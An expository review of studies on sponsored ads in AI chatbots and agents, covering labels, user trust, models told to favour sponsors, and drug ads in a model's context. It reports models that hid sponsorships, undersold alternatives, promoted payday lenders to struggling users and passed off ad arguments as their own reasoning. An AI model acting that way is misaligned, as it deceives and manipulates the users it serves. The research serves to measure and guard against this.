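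Two hypothetical users might both rate their trust in an assistant at 4 on a single seven-point scale. One has hardly used it and has no strong feelings about it. The other has had years of good answers from it but has also noticed that it earns money from shoe companies. On separate scales for trust and distrust, the first might score 3 and 2, and the second 6 and 5. The second user would probably keep using the assistant but look up the knee advice somewhere else. An average from the single scale would not show this difference between them.

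One objection to treating trust and distrust as separate is that questions about distrust are usually worded negatively, and people don't answer negative questions as exact opposites of positive ones. Some agree with whatever they read, and others misread a "not". Two scales can therefore give different results even if they measure one underlying attitude. The evidence for a real distinction would be stronger if distrust predicted something that trust didn't, such as how often people check an answer.

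The failure to reduce distrust is also a null result, so it doesn't establish that the remedies had no effect. But the result makes sense, because labels and explanations gave users more information about a biased agent without removing its bias, so shoppers were right to keep distrusting it.

Whether distrust is useful depends on whether people direct it at the right agents. *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations* approached warnings about biased agents through signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to raise the alarm. The usual measure of that ability is:

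d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of biased agents people identify as biased, and the false alarm rate is the share of neutral agents they wrongly identify as biased. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

In an invented example, people with no warning suspect 30% of biased agents and 10% of neutral ones. This gives a d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, of 0.76. A vague warning that shopping software may be biased raises these figures to 50% and 24%, but d′ is 0.71, so people have become more suspicious without getting any better at telling biased agents from neutral ones. If a notice instead raised suspicion of biased agents to 50% and left suspicion of neutral ones at 10%, d′ would be 1.28. A study that used only biased agents could not distinguish the two outcomes, because people would suspect 50% of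 those agents in both.

### What users already knew

Wang and Wang (2019), in *Effects of Sponsorship Disclosure on Perceived Integrity of Biased Recommendation Agents*, looked more closely at labels alone, using a laboratory experiment with a biased agent. They examined whether people's reactions depended on how much they already knew about sponsorship in such software. They focused on perceived integrity, the kind of trust that sponsorship most obviously threatens.

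The label weakened the feeling that the agent had broken an implied contract for people who already knew that sponsorship was common, but it did not do so for people who knew little about sponsorship.

Wang and Wang's findings partly match the Bayesian example, in which a label reassured the informed user and made the naive user more suspicious. The findings for informed users fit well. For less informed users, Wang and Wang found that labels failed to help, but not that they did harm.

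The label also made the agent seem more transparent, whatever people knew beforehand, and those who found it more transparent rated its integrity higher. Wang and Wang observe that many companies don't comply with the disclosure rules, probably because they fear losing users' trust. Their results give such companies little reason to hide sponsorship from well-informed users. As more people learn that assistants carry ads, labels may do more for trust than they did when the ads were new.

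The earlier experiment found that labels without explanations didn't raise trust in a biased agent. Labels can still improve perceived integrity through transparency without raising overall trust, because another effect could offset the gain or because trust could include more than integrity. Both studies relied on mediation analysis, which is easy to over-interpret.

### A sales assistant in a shop, and what mediation can show

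For *How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI-Powered Retail*, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions (NIM) asked 555 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine shopping for a tablet in a store with the help of an AI terminal. The terminal used an avatar with a voice in half the conditions and a simple touchscreen in the other half. Participants then saw three tablets and chose one.

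In the baseline version, one tablet had a "recommended" label and there was no mention of a sponsor. In the "aligned" version, the recommended tablet was also marked "sponsored". In the "divergent" version, the "sponsored" label was on a different tablet.

The divergent version comes close to testing spillover directly, because it shows whether people still follow an unlabelled recommendation when another product on the screen is labelled as sponsored. NIM found no direct effect of sponsorship labels on whether people followed the recommendation, and no significant difference between the aligned and divergent versions. But the labels made the assistant seem to have less integrity, and people who thought it had less integrity were less likely to follow its advice, so NIM concludes that the labels reduced compliance indirectly.

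Mediation analysis divides the effect of a label into two parts:

- *a* is the label's effect on perceived integrity.
- *b* is the difference in following the advice that goes with one extra point of integrity, among people who saw the same label.
- *c′* is whatever effect of the label remains, called the direct effect.

In a simple linear model, the total effect is *c′* + *a* × *b*. Suppose that a label lowers perceived integrity by 0.4 points (*a*), and that each additional point of integrity is associated with a 10-percentage-point increase in following the advice (*b*). The indirect effect is −0.4 × 10, or −4 percentage points. If the label also draws attention to the recommended tablet and so adds 3 percentage points (*c′*), the total effect is only −1 percentage point. A label can therefore reduce trust enough to affect choices but change the choices very little overall, because the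 two effects mostly offset each other.

The evidence is weakest for *b*, the effect of perceived integrity on whether people follow the assistant's suggestions. Researchers assign labels at random, so a difference in perceived integrity between the groups is good evidence that the labels caused it. They don't randomize perceived integrity itself, so its correlation with following suggestions may have other explanations. People who like new technology may both think well of the assistant and do what it suggests, and people who have just picked the recommended tablet may rate the assistant more highly to justify their choice.

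Suppose that perceived integrity has no effect on choices, that the label doesn't affect choices in any other way, and that people who like technology rate the assistant higher and follow it more often. The researchers could still find that each point of integrity goes with 10 percentage points more compliance. They would then estimate the same indirect effect of −4 points, along with a direct effect of +4 points that cancels it. With ordinary sampling error, the direct effect might not be statistically significant, and they would report only the indirect one.

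The same caution applies to the claim by Wang and colleagues that feelings of contract violation explain the changes in trust. Their experiments are good evidence that combining labels with explanations raised trust, but much weaker evidence of why. Sah and colleagues tested their explanation more directly in their lottery experiments. They also began with a mediation analysis of what clients reported after choosing, but they then changed the pressure itself by removing the adviser's knowledge or presence, and compliance fell. A comparable test for an assistant would keep the label fixed and change users' reasons to believe in the assistant's integrity, for example by showing some of them an independent audit of its answers.

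NIM also found that the labels lowered perceived integrity when people used the touchscreen but not when they talked to the avatar, and this finding doesn't depend on mediation. The sponsor was the same in both versions, so the avatar gave people no better reason to trust the advice. NIM recommends that retailers place sponsored recommendations in engaging assistants, but also warns that shoppers may be more open to sponsors' influence there without realising it. ChatGPT's conversations are more like the avatar than the touchscreen, so stable trust after a label appears could come from the conversation's appeal rather than a considered judgement about the ads.

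## Experiments with labelled ads in AI chatbots

A recommendation agent suggests products, but a chatbot can also argue for one of them, answer the shopper's objections and play down the alternatives. A label on a chatbot's ad therefore has more persuasion to counteract. Three recent experiments put labelled ads into chatbots' answers. A fourth had no ads. It placed warnings above a flattering chatbot and measured how much people trusted the chatbot and how much it influenced them.

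| Study | People and models | Paid material | Label | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 179 people using GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 | Products worked into the text of replies | Small "Sponsored" link below the reply | Opinions of the chatbot as a whole |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012 people using a search page or one of five models | One promoted book in every five | "Sponsored" tag on the book, plus an advance warning | Which book people chose |
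| Ai and colleagues | A small panel judging 258 existing conversations | A short ad in one of four positions | The word "Sponsored" before the ad | Which position people preferred |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI* | 2,610 people using GPT-4o | None | Banner above the chat | Trust in the chatbot and its influence |

Participants in these experiments were never asked whether they believed a later, unsponsored answer. The evidence on spillover is therefore indirect and comes mostly from their opinions of the chatbot as a whole.

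### Opinions before and after people think about ads

Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and gave it a simple advertising system. The system identified the topic of each request, inferred the user's age, occupation and interests from the conversation, and picked one of ten brands at random. It then prompted the model to mention that brand in any reply where it was relevant. People used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Products came up about eight times in the average conversation, probably more often than a company would risk.

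The "Sponsored" link appeared below each reply that contained an ad, but it didn't mark the paid sentences. Users had to click the link to find out which products were ads, and no more than four people did. About half noticed the link without clicking it, so they knew that something in the reply was sponsored, but not what. They could reasonably have doubted the whole reply, including the parts that nobody had paid for. A tag on a single item gives users less reason to doubt the rest of the reply.

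Participants rated the chatbot before the questionnaire mentioned advertising. With GPT-4o, the version with labels scored lower on every scale than the version with hidden ads. At least some of that loss of trust was warranted, since the chatbot was inserting ads into people's work. In one participant's cover letter, it included a sentence about using Canva, a design program, to make teaching materials.

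Most of the complaints came later, when the questions were about products and ads. People described advertising through chatbots as manipulative, biased and intrusive, and some who had noticed the label wrote that they "felt angered and felt tricked". Twenty-two people said the ads had reduced their trust. Yet 120 of the 179 said they generally trusted the chatbot, mostly because it had been accurate and helpful.

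The complaints are weak evidence of the ads' effect. When asked about the benefits and drawbacks of advertising through chatbots, 71% of people who had used a version with ads gave mainly negative answers, but so did 58% of those whose chatbot had no ads. With groups this small, that difference could be due to chance. Many participants seem to have disliked the idea of ads in chatbots whether or not they had just seen any. Tang and colleagues also didn't collect ratings again after telling people about the hidden ads, so they didn't measure trust among people who learn that ads were hidden (F).

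More people tried to deal with the ads by talking to the chatbot than by clicking the link. About 18 asked it about its advertising, and many told it to leave the ads out. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a seafood company it kept mentioning. GPT-4o tended to drop the ads when people complained, while GPT-3.5 struggled to.

Users can ask an assistant whether it is advertising to them, and its reply works as another label. A false reply could damage trust more than a missing label would. This could be a problem even when ads are separate from the answer. ChatGPT, for example, has no access by default to the ads shown beside its answers, so it may be unable to explain them accurately.

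### What 179 people can show

In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, Holtz (2026) reviewed the experiment at an FTC conference, where it appeared under its later title, *Ads that Talk Back*. Holtz, a researcher at Columbia Business School, noted that the sample was relatively small, though not by the standards of research on human-computer interaction. The experiment may therefore have found no difference in some cases because it had too little statistical power to detect a real effect. Holtz disclosed a paid part-time position at OpenAI, which sells ads in its chatbot, but anyone can check the criticism about statistical power with a short calculation.

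The experiment had six groups of 28 to 31 people, one for each combination of model and advertising. Comparing two groups of 30 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Holtz suggested analysing the two models together, which would double the size of the groups and reduce the detectable difference to about 0.5. The warnings about flattery lowered moral trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take nearly 500 people in each group.

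Small samples also tend to exaggerate the differences they reveal, because only a large difference stands out in a group of 30. The high ratings for hidden ads may be exaggerated in this way. They also seem to depend on how well the model disguises the ads. Among people who noticed products in the replies, those shown GPT-4o's hidden ads felt most positive about the products, and those shown GPT-3.5's felt most negative. Both models are now old, and newer ones can presumably mention a brand at least as smoothly as GPT-4o did.

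Tang and colleagues excluded 21 of the 200 people they recruited. Some had finished too quickly or hadn't used the chatbot, but others withdrew after learning that the study had deceived them. If those who withdrew were among the most offended, the results understate how much people mind hidden ads.

Holtz also asked whether a similar experiment with sponsored search results would have had different results. A larger experiment has since compared search with chatbots, but it labelled the sponsored products only in a chatbot.

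### Labels and the choice of a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers later had to pay them its price instead. A randomly selected fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored, so someone who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

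One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four groups used a chatbot running on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. After choosing, everyone said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it had favoured. The last column of the table shows what share of the books each person named were actually sponsored, averaged across people and counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

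| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

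On its own, moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised that rate by 34 percentage points compared with a chatbot that gave neutral descriptions. With labels and a warning, the increase was still 29 points.

That reduction of 5.7 points could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a real effect, because the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The researchers had planned for about 400 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. Reliably detecting one of 5.7 would take almost 1,200 per group. Still, even a fall of 15 points would have removed less than half of the chatbot's influence, so the experiment is good evidence that these labels didn't neutralise it.

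The effect of labels may also differ between models. With four of the five, people chose fewer sponsored books when there were labels, by an average of 10 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 they chose more, 60% with labels compared with 48% without. One possible reason is that the unlabelled chatbot was instructed to conceal the sponsorship, which may have made GPT-5.2 promote books less forcefully. But only about 80 people used each model in each version, and singling out one model after seeing the results makes chance patterns look meaningful.

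Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with newly recruited participants. The two groups might have differed slightly for reasons unrelated to the labels, which also weakens the comparison.

Labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, yet 60% of the people who were shown them, and had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, still said they had noticed no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels, while others may have seen them but decided that open promotion doesn't count as bias. The 35.1% figure therefore probably understates how many people recognised the ads. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge what the chatbot told them.

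The table also gives a rough idea of how many people notice hidden promotion in a single session. When the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, 22% noticed bias, and most of them named the right books. When it tried to be subtle, only 15% did. Some of those were probably guessing, because about 11% also reported bias when the chatbot used neutral descriptions. The sponsors' sales were about a third lower with subtle promotion, but a company worried about being caught might accept that.

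No one answered a question about trust after choosing a book. The closest measure, a rating of the overall experience with the assistant, averaged 4.16 out of 5 without labels and 4.03 with them. After correction for the number of comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

In every group that saw labelled ads in this experiment, the chatbot was also trying to sell the sponsored books. No group saw sponsored books with labels and neutral descriptions, which would have been closer to the ads that OpenAI and Google say they sell. The weak effect of the labels is therefore evidence about chatbots that are paid to steer users towards products, and a label on a separate ad below an independent answer could work much better.

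### What the labels left unmarked

The chatbot promoted sponsored books partly by underselling the others. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to classify how the chatbot described each book, and checked a sample of the classifications against human judgements. Without labels, the chatbot added discouraging caveats to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points. It also gave unsponsored books perfunctory descriptions more often, by 42 points. Both gaps were nearly the same with labels.

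These two habits predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. They may not have caused it, because the chatbot adapted its methods to each conversation and may have used these two most with people who were already easy to persuade. If they did cause it, that would explain why labels had so little effect, since the label was on the sponsored book while much of the persuasion was in the descriptions of the others.

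Suppose a reader would otherwise rate all five books on the screen 6 out of 10. The chatbot's praise raises the sponsored book to 8, and its lukewarm descriptions lower the others to 5. The reader sees the label and correctly subtracts the two points that the praise added. The sponsored book is back at 6 but the others are still at 5, so the reader chooses the sponsored book even after fully correcting for the praise.

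The sponsorship had changed the descriptions of the other four books, so they were sponsored content too, but none had a label. A reader who assumed that unmarked descriptions were independent would have trusted them too much. Labels on individual products can't fix this form of the implied truth effect. The runner would face the same problem if ChatGPT described a sponsor's shoes accurately but mentioned drawbacks only for the other three pairs.

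When the chatbot could mention sponsorship openly, it also occasionally promoted a book by presenting sponsorship as a sign that the book was good or especially relevant. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship did not indicate quality, as paid advertising may have done in the restaurant app.

### Second thoughts after the experiment

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and gave everyone a second chance to swap their book for a dollar, 23 people in the group with labels gave up their book and three gave up the dollar for the book. In the group without labels, the numbers were 26 and five. The groups may have reacted similarly because both had just learned that the experiment was about manipulation, which the labels hadn't revealed.

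The share of people who kept their books also fell by 3.2 percentage points in the group whose chatbot gave neutral descriptions. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built through conversation may be unusually fragile once people learn of a commercial motive. That may be right, but the two-point difference between these groups could also be due to chance. The larger falls, of about five points, occurred in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, so they may reflect how people feel about persuasion rather than chatbots.

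Some of these second thoughts could be spillover. If people gave up unsponsored books, the news about sponsorship had reduced their confidence in those recommendations too. But Salvi and colleagues report the changes only for each group as a whole, without separating people who had chosen sponsored books from those who hadn't.

The chatbot with neutral descriptions would be the cleanest test, because it hadn't undersold any of the books. Fourteen people in that group gave up the book they had chosen. About 73% of the group had chosen an unsponsored book, so if those 14 were typical, around ten of them lost confidence in an unpaid recommendation. They may not have been, since people who had just learned that their book was sponsored had more reason to change their minds. The researchers' data could settle the question without a new experiment.

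### Where readers prefer a labelled ad

To compare ad positions, Ai and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, matched each to a relevant ad of about 25 words, and inserted the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. A language model adjusted the ad's wording to fit each position. Readers compared two positions at a time, with either both ads labelled or neither.

The researchers turned these comparisons into a score for each position with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from head-to-head results. If two positions have scores v₁ and v₂, and ties are left out, the chance that a reader prefers the first is:

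P(first preferred) = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

The four scores add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if readers had no preference.

| Position of the ad | Score without a label | Score with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

By the formula, readers with a preference would choose an ad after the answer over one late in the answer 44% of the time when the ads are unlabelled and 59% of the time when they are labelled. An ad in the middle of an answer seems to read smoothly unless a label interrupts it.

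When readers judged which version felt "more trustworthy and less manipulative", they again favoured placing hidden ads inside the answer, where they blended in, and labelled ads after it, where they were easiest to separate. A company that tested only hidden ads could conclude that users prefer them inside the answer, where they are hardest to tell from unpaid content.

Labels also brought the interests of readers and advertisers closer together. Without labels, readers preferred the ad late in the answer but said they would be more likely to click it after the answer. With labels, they both preferred the ad after the answer and said they would be most likely to click it there. This gives companies a reason to put labelled ads below the answer, as OpenAI does, although people's stated willingness to click is a poor measure of whether they actually would.

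These results can't show whether a label makes an ad seem more manipulative, because no one compared a labelled ad with an unlabelled one. The readers were also unusual: they were students and researchers at universities in the United States, Canada and China. The paper gives their number as 12 in one place and about 30 in another. They had to copy out the ad's text as an attention check, so everyone whose judgements counted had found the ad, whereas many people who used the chatbot built by Tang and colleagues never realised they were seeing ads.

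### Losing trust without losing influence

The flattery experiment shows more directly how a label can affect trust and influence differently. In it, a chatbot took participants' side in a real dispute. Some participants saw no banner, and the others saw one of three. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to their relationships and well-being.

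The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two more explicit warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and reduced moral trust by more. They also made the chatbot seem less objective, but didn't change how understood and cared for people felt. A sponsorship label might also reduce moral trust more than trust in performance, since it too casts doubt on a source's motives more than on its ability.

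The explicit warnings did little to make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI* suggests that flattery may work through feelings that a warning doesn't change, or that people think warnings apply to others.

The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in performance. The first two differences could be due to chance and the third probably wasn't, but that doesn't mean the effects differ in size. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out a meaningful effect only if the data excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Only one of the four tests, which covered two explicit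 warnings and two measures of influence, met that standard.

In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot compared with hidden ads, while in the one by Salvi and colleagues, labels left most of the chatbot's influence on choices intact. A label could therefore reduce trust in an assistant to some extent without giving users much protection. But no experiment with ads has shown both effects in the same people, and the evidence for the loss of trust comes from very small groups. The flattery experiment measured both, but its banners warned about a fault in everything the chatbot wrote. A "Sponsored" tag applies to one product, so it may do less damage to trust in the chatbot's other answers.

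If labels fail to protect people's choices, the assistant could lose more trust later. Holtz reports that Nosko and Tadelis found a similar effect in online marketplaces, where buyers misled into dealing with bad sellers came to think less of the whole marketplace. A runner who buys a sponsor's shoes on ChatGPT's advice and finds them painful might likewise stop trusting its advice about knees, even if the shoe recommendation was clearly labelled.

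The e-book experiment was unlikely to produce that kind of disappointment. The researchers drew the catalogue from lists of readers' favourite books, and the system suggested titles that matched each person's request, whether or not they were sponsored. People in every group were about equally confident that their book would suit them. If a sponsored product is worse than the alternatives, users may not find out until weeks after an eleven-minute experiment ends.

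## Tests of whether sponsorship changes the rest of a model's answer

The runner is right to doubt ChatGPT's knee advice if the sponsor affected it. Researchers can test for such an effect by asking a model the same question with and without a sponsor and comparing the answers. In some tests they have told the model to promote the sponsor, and in others they have put an ad in the text the model reads before it answers. OpenAI says its ad system does neither of these things by default.

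### Models told to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) classified the ways a company's interests can conflict with a user's. They started from linguists' maxims of conversation, which require a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the listener needs but no more. For example, interrupting a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product breaks the rule about quantity, and leaving out its price also breaks the rule about clarity. They also drew on advertising law, under which hiding a sponsorship may count as deception.

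In their main experiment, 23 models acted as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) named some sponsoring airlines and mildly encouraged the model to favour them. The model then had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. In the April 2026 version of the paper, which Wu and colleagues revised in August, models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose jobs and circumstances suggested that they were well off, and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time overall. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it in 57% of trials with richer users but never to poorer ones.

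Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence would require subtracting the rate without a sponsor from these rates. That rate should be close to zero, since few people would recommend paying almost double for a similar flight.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest usually made them recommend the sponsored flight less often. It mostly had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended that flight more than 90% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that such an instruction will work on a particular model without testing it.

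In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in up to 94% of trials. In another experiment, a student asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services. In a further one, a person in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans. In both of these, the system prompt instructed the model to promote the sponsors when this was necessary for the user's benefit.

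| Model | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a study service | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | 47% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–43% | 81–84% | 0% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | 39% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The first two columns cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, from models that reasoned before answering, and the ranges span results for poorer and richer users. No model did well on everything. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted a payday lender and never talked up the sponsored flight, but its replies that mentioned the flight didn't identify the airline as a sponsor. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any reply, so fact-checking the replies wouldn't have revealed the sponsor's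 influence.

Answers to questions unrelated to buying anything seem to suffer less. Every model tried to solve the maths problem, even those that then advertised a study service. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang and colleagues found that prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores by roughly 2% on some standard tests. Neither result covers a question like the runner's, which isn't about a product but is closely related to one.

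### What a replication found

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also tested. The open-weight models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer users.

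The replication also confirmed that the user's wealth affects models' recommendations far more than the site's commission does. When Maier and colleagues raised the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight about 80 percentage points more often. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by only a few points. The model evidently followed the instruction to favour sponsors unless the flight seemed too expensive for the user, rather than maximising the site's income.

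Maier and colleagues report a close match for GPT-3.5's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, with an estimate of 0.81 against 0.86 in the original. But the two numbers may be on different scales. The 0.81 is the intercept of a logistic regression, which corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The original figures all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning is zero, which as an intercept would mean that it recommended the sponsor half the time. If the original figures are probabilities, the tendency was weaker in the replication, at about 69% against 86%.

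The exact rates also depend on which model classifies the replies. Both teams used GPT-4o. When Maier and colleagues had two other models classify the same replies from the open-weight models, the share classed as recommending the sponsor rose from 47% to 65% with one and 71% with the other. The results for concealment differed even more. GPT-4o classed 33% of replies as hiding the sponsorship, while an open-weight model classed only 5% that way. The concealment figures from Wu and colleagues are therefore less certain than their figures for which flight a model picked.

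Unlike the original study, the replication tested what users could do about the problem. Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| Request added to the user's message | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
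| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title gives the table most of the credit, but the request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The same rule without a table worked almost as well on the open-weight models, so the table may have added little. The experiment didn't test a request for a table that left the choice of flight to the model.

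These requests work when the user knows what matters and can put it in a column. A runner comparing shoes could ask for a table of price, weight and width. Explanations for the knee can't be ranked by price, and a sponsor could influence which ones the table included.

Maier and colleagues don't expect comparison tables to help with payday loans either, because someone in financial distress can't easily shop around. The two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. But a program counted every reply that contained certain company names or phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted warnings against payday loans. After reading 30 replies, Maier and colleagues estimated this error at below 2%. Even if none of the 30 was a warning, the true share could be as high as about 10%, which would still leave a very high rate of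 promotion.

All these experiments show what models do when an operator's instructions favour a sponsor. They are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers are steered, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and OpenAI says it doesn't let ads change the answers. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues that evaluators should test the whole configured system that produces an answer, not just the underlying model. Its search found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering.

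### A labelled ad that the model reads

A sponsor can influence a model's answer even if nobody tells the model to promote anything. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (The Lancet Digital Health, November 2026). They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, sometimes alone and sometimes immediately after a real drug ad. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the patient's details and the treatment options were the same either way.

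In the main experiment in Jeannot's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), the model chose one of four drugs. The ad was clearly labelled as paid and described the product without asking the model to recommend it. Models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. This difference of about 13 percentage points measures commercial influence almost exactly as Qiu and Mei define it.

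The effect varied widely between models. The ads raised the rate at which models chose the advertised drug by more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. They had no net effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

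The ads didn't clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly worse drugs. They mostly changed which of several appropriate treatments a model recommended, so a doctor who read one answer would find nothing wrong with it. If an ad made a model put worn-out shoes first among the possible causes of the runner's knee pain, only a comparison of many answers with and without the ad would reveal the ad's influence.

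When models explained their choices in their own words, they mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of responses, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Explanations that favoured the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other explanations. A reader would have seen the sponsor's arguments presented as the model's own reasoning, usually with no mention of the ad.

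The model could read the "paid" label, but the ad still affected its advice. A model processes the label and the sales pitch as parts of the same text, and may not reliably discount the pitch because of the label. The newest Claude models showed no net effect, which suggests that this influence isn't inevitable, although shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The experiment compared a labelled ad with no ad, so it estimates the effect of the ad but not the effect of labelling it. An unlabelled ad might have influenced the models more. The comparison also can't show whether the models were influenced by the sponsorship or by the information in the ad. A paragraph about dapagliflozin from a medical textbook, in the same position, might also have made models choose dapagliflozin more often. Each conversation contained only one question, so it isn't clear whether an ad read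 early in a conversation still affects answers ten questions later.

An answer produced without an ad may still be biased. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models strongly favoured well-known drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient, presumably because years of marketing had influenced the text the models learned from. Removing an ad removes one sponsor's added influence but not this older bias.

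### Ads in the results that agents read

Some models already read ads outside the laboratory. An AI agent often answers a question by calling outside tools, such as a shop's product search, and many of these tools use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool's reply goes into the model's context, the text it works from. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues looked for ads in these replies (*Ads for Agents*, 2026).

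Ads are still rare in MCP tools. Of 101,363 publicly accessible MCP addresses, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to the researchers' queries. These figures don't measure how often people use each tool, so one popular shopping tool could expose more users to ads than hundreds of obscure ones. They also leave out tools that require a login.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Pouryousef and colleagues also checked whether each ad named the advertiser, explained why it had appeared, stated the commercial relationship and was separate from unpaid results, and 42.2% did none of these things. Almost two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission if someone buys. The tool might have listed the product anyway, so a missing label doesn't always mean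 money changed the selection.

Even a proper label reaches the user only if the model passes it on. If models passed labels on as often as they mentioned the drug ads, users would learn about fewer than 3 in 100 of these ads. Though the two settings differ, this roughly illustrates how badly the usual approach to disclosure fits agents, since advertising rules are written for people who see the ad next to its label.

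Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach a standard set of facts to each paid item, including who the advertiser is, why it was selected and where its link leads. The agent's app could then show these facts to the user regardless of what the model wrote. This would solve the problem of lost labels, but the model would still read the ad, and the drug experiment gives little reason to think that its answer would be unaffected.

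### Keeping the ad away from the model

The more reliable protection is for the model never to see the ad. In October 2026 OpenAI described how ChatGPT selects ads, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might match.
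2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other programs check whether each candidate is eligible and relevant and how likely people are to engage with it. They also apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates.
4. An auction decides which ad wins the place and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
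6. The winning ad appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

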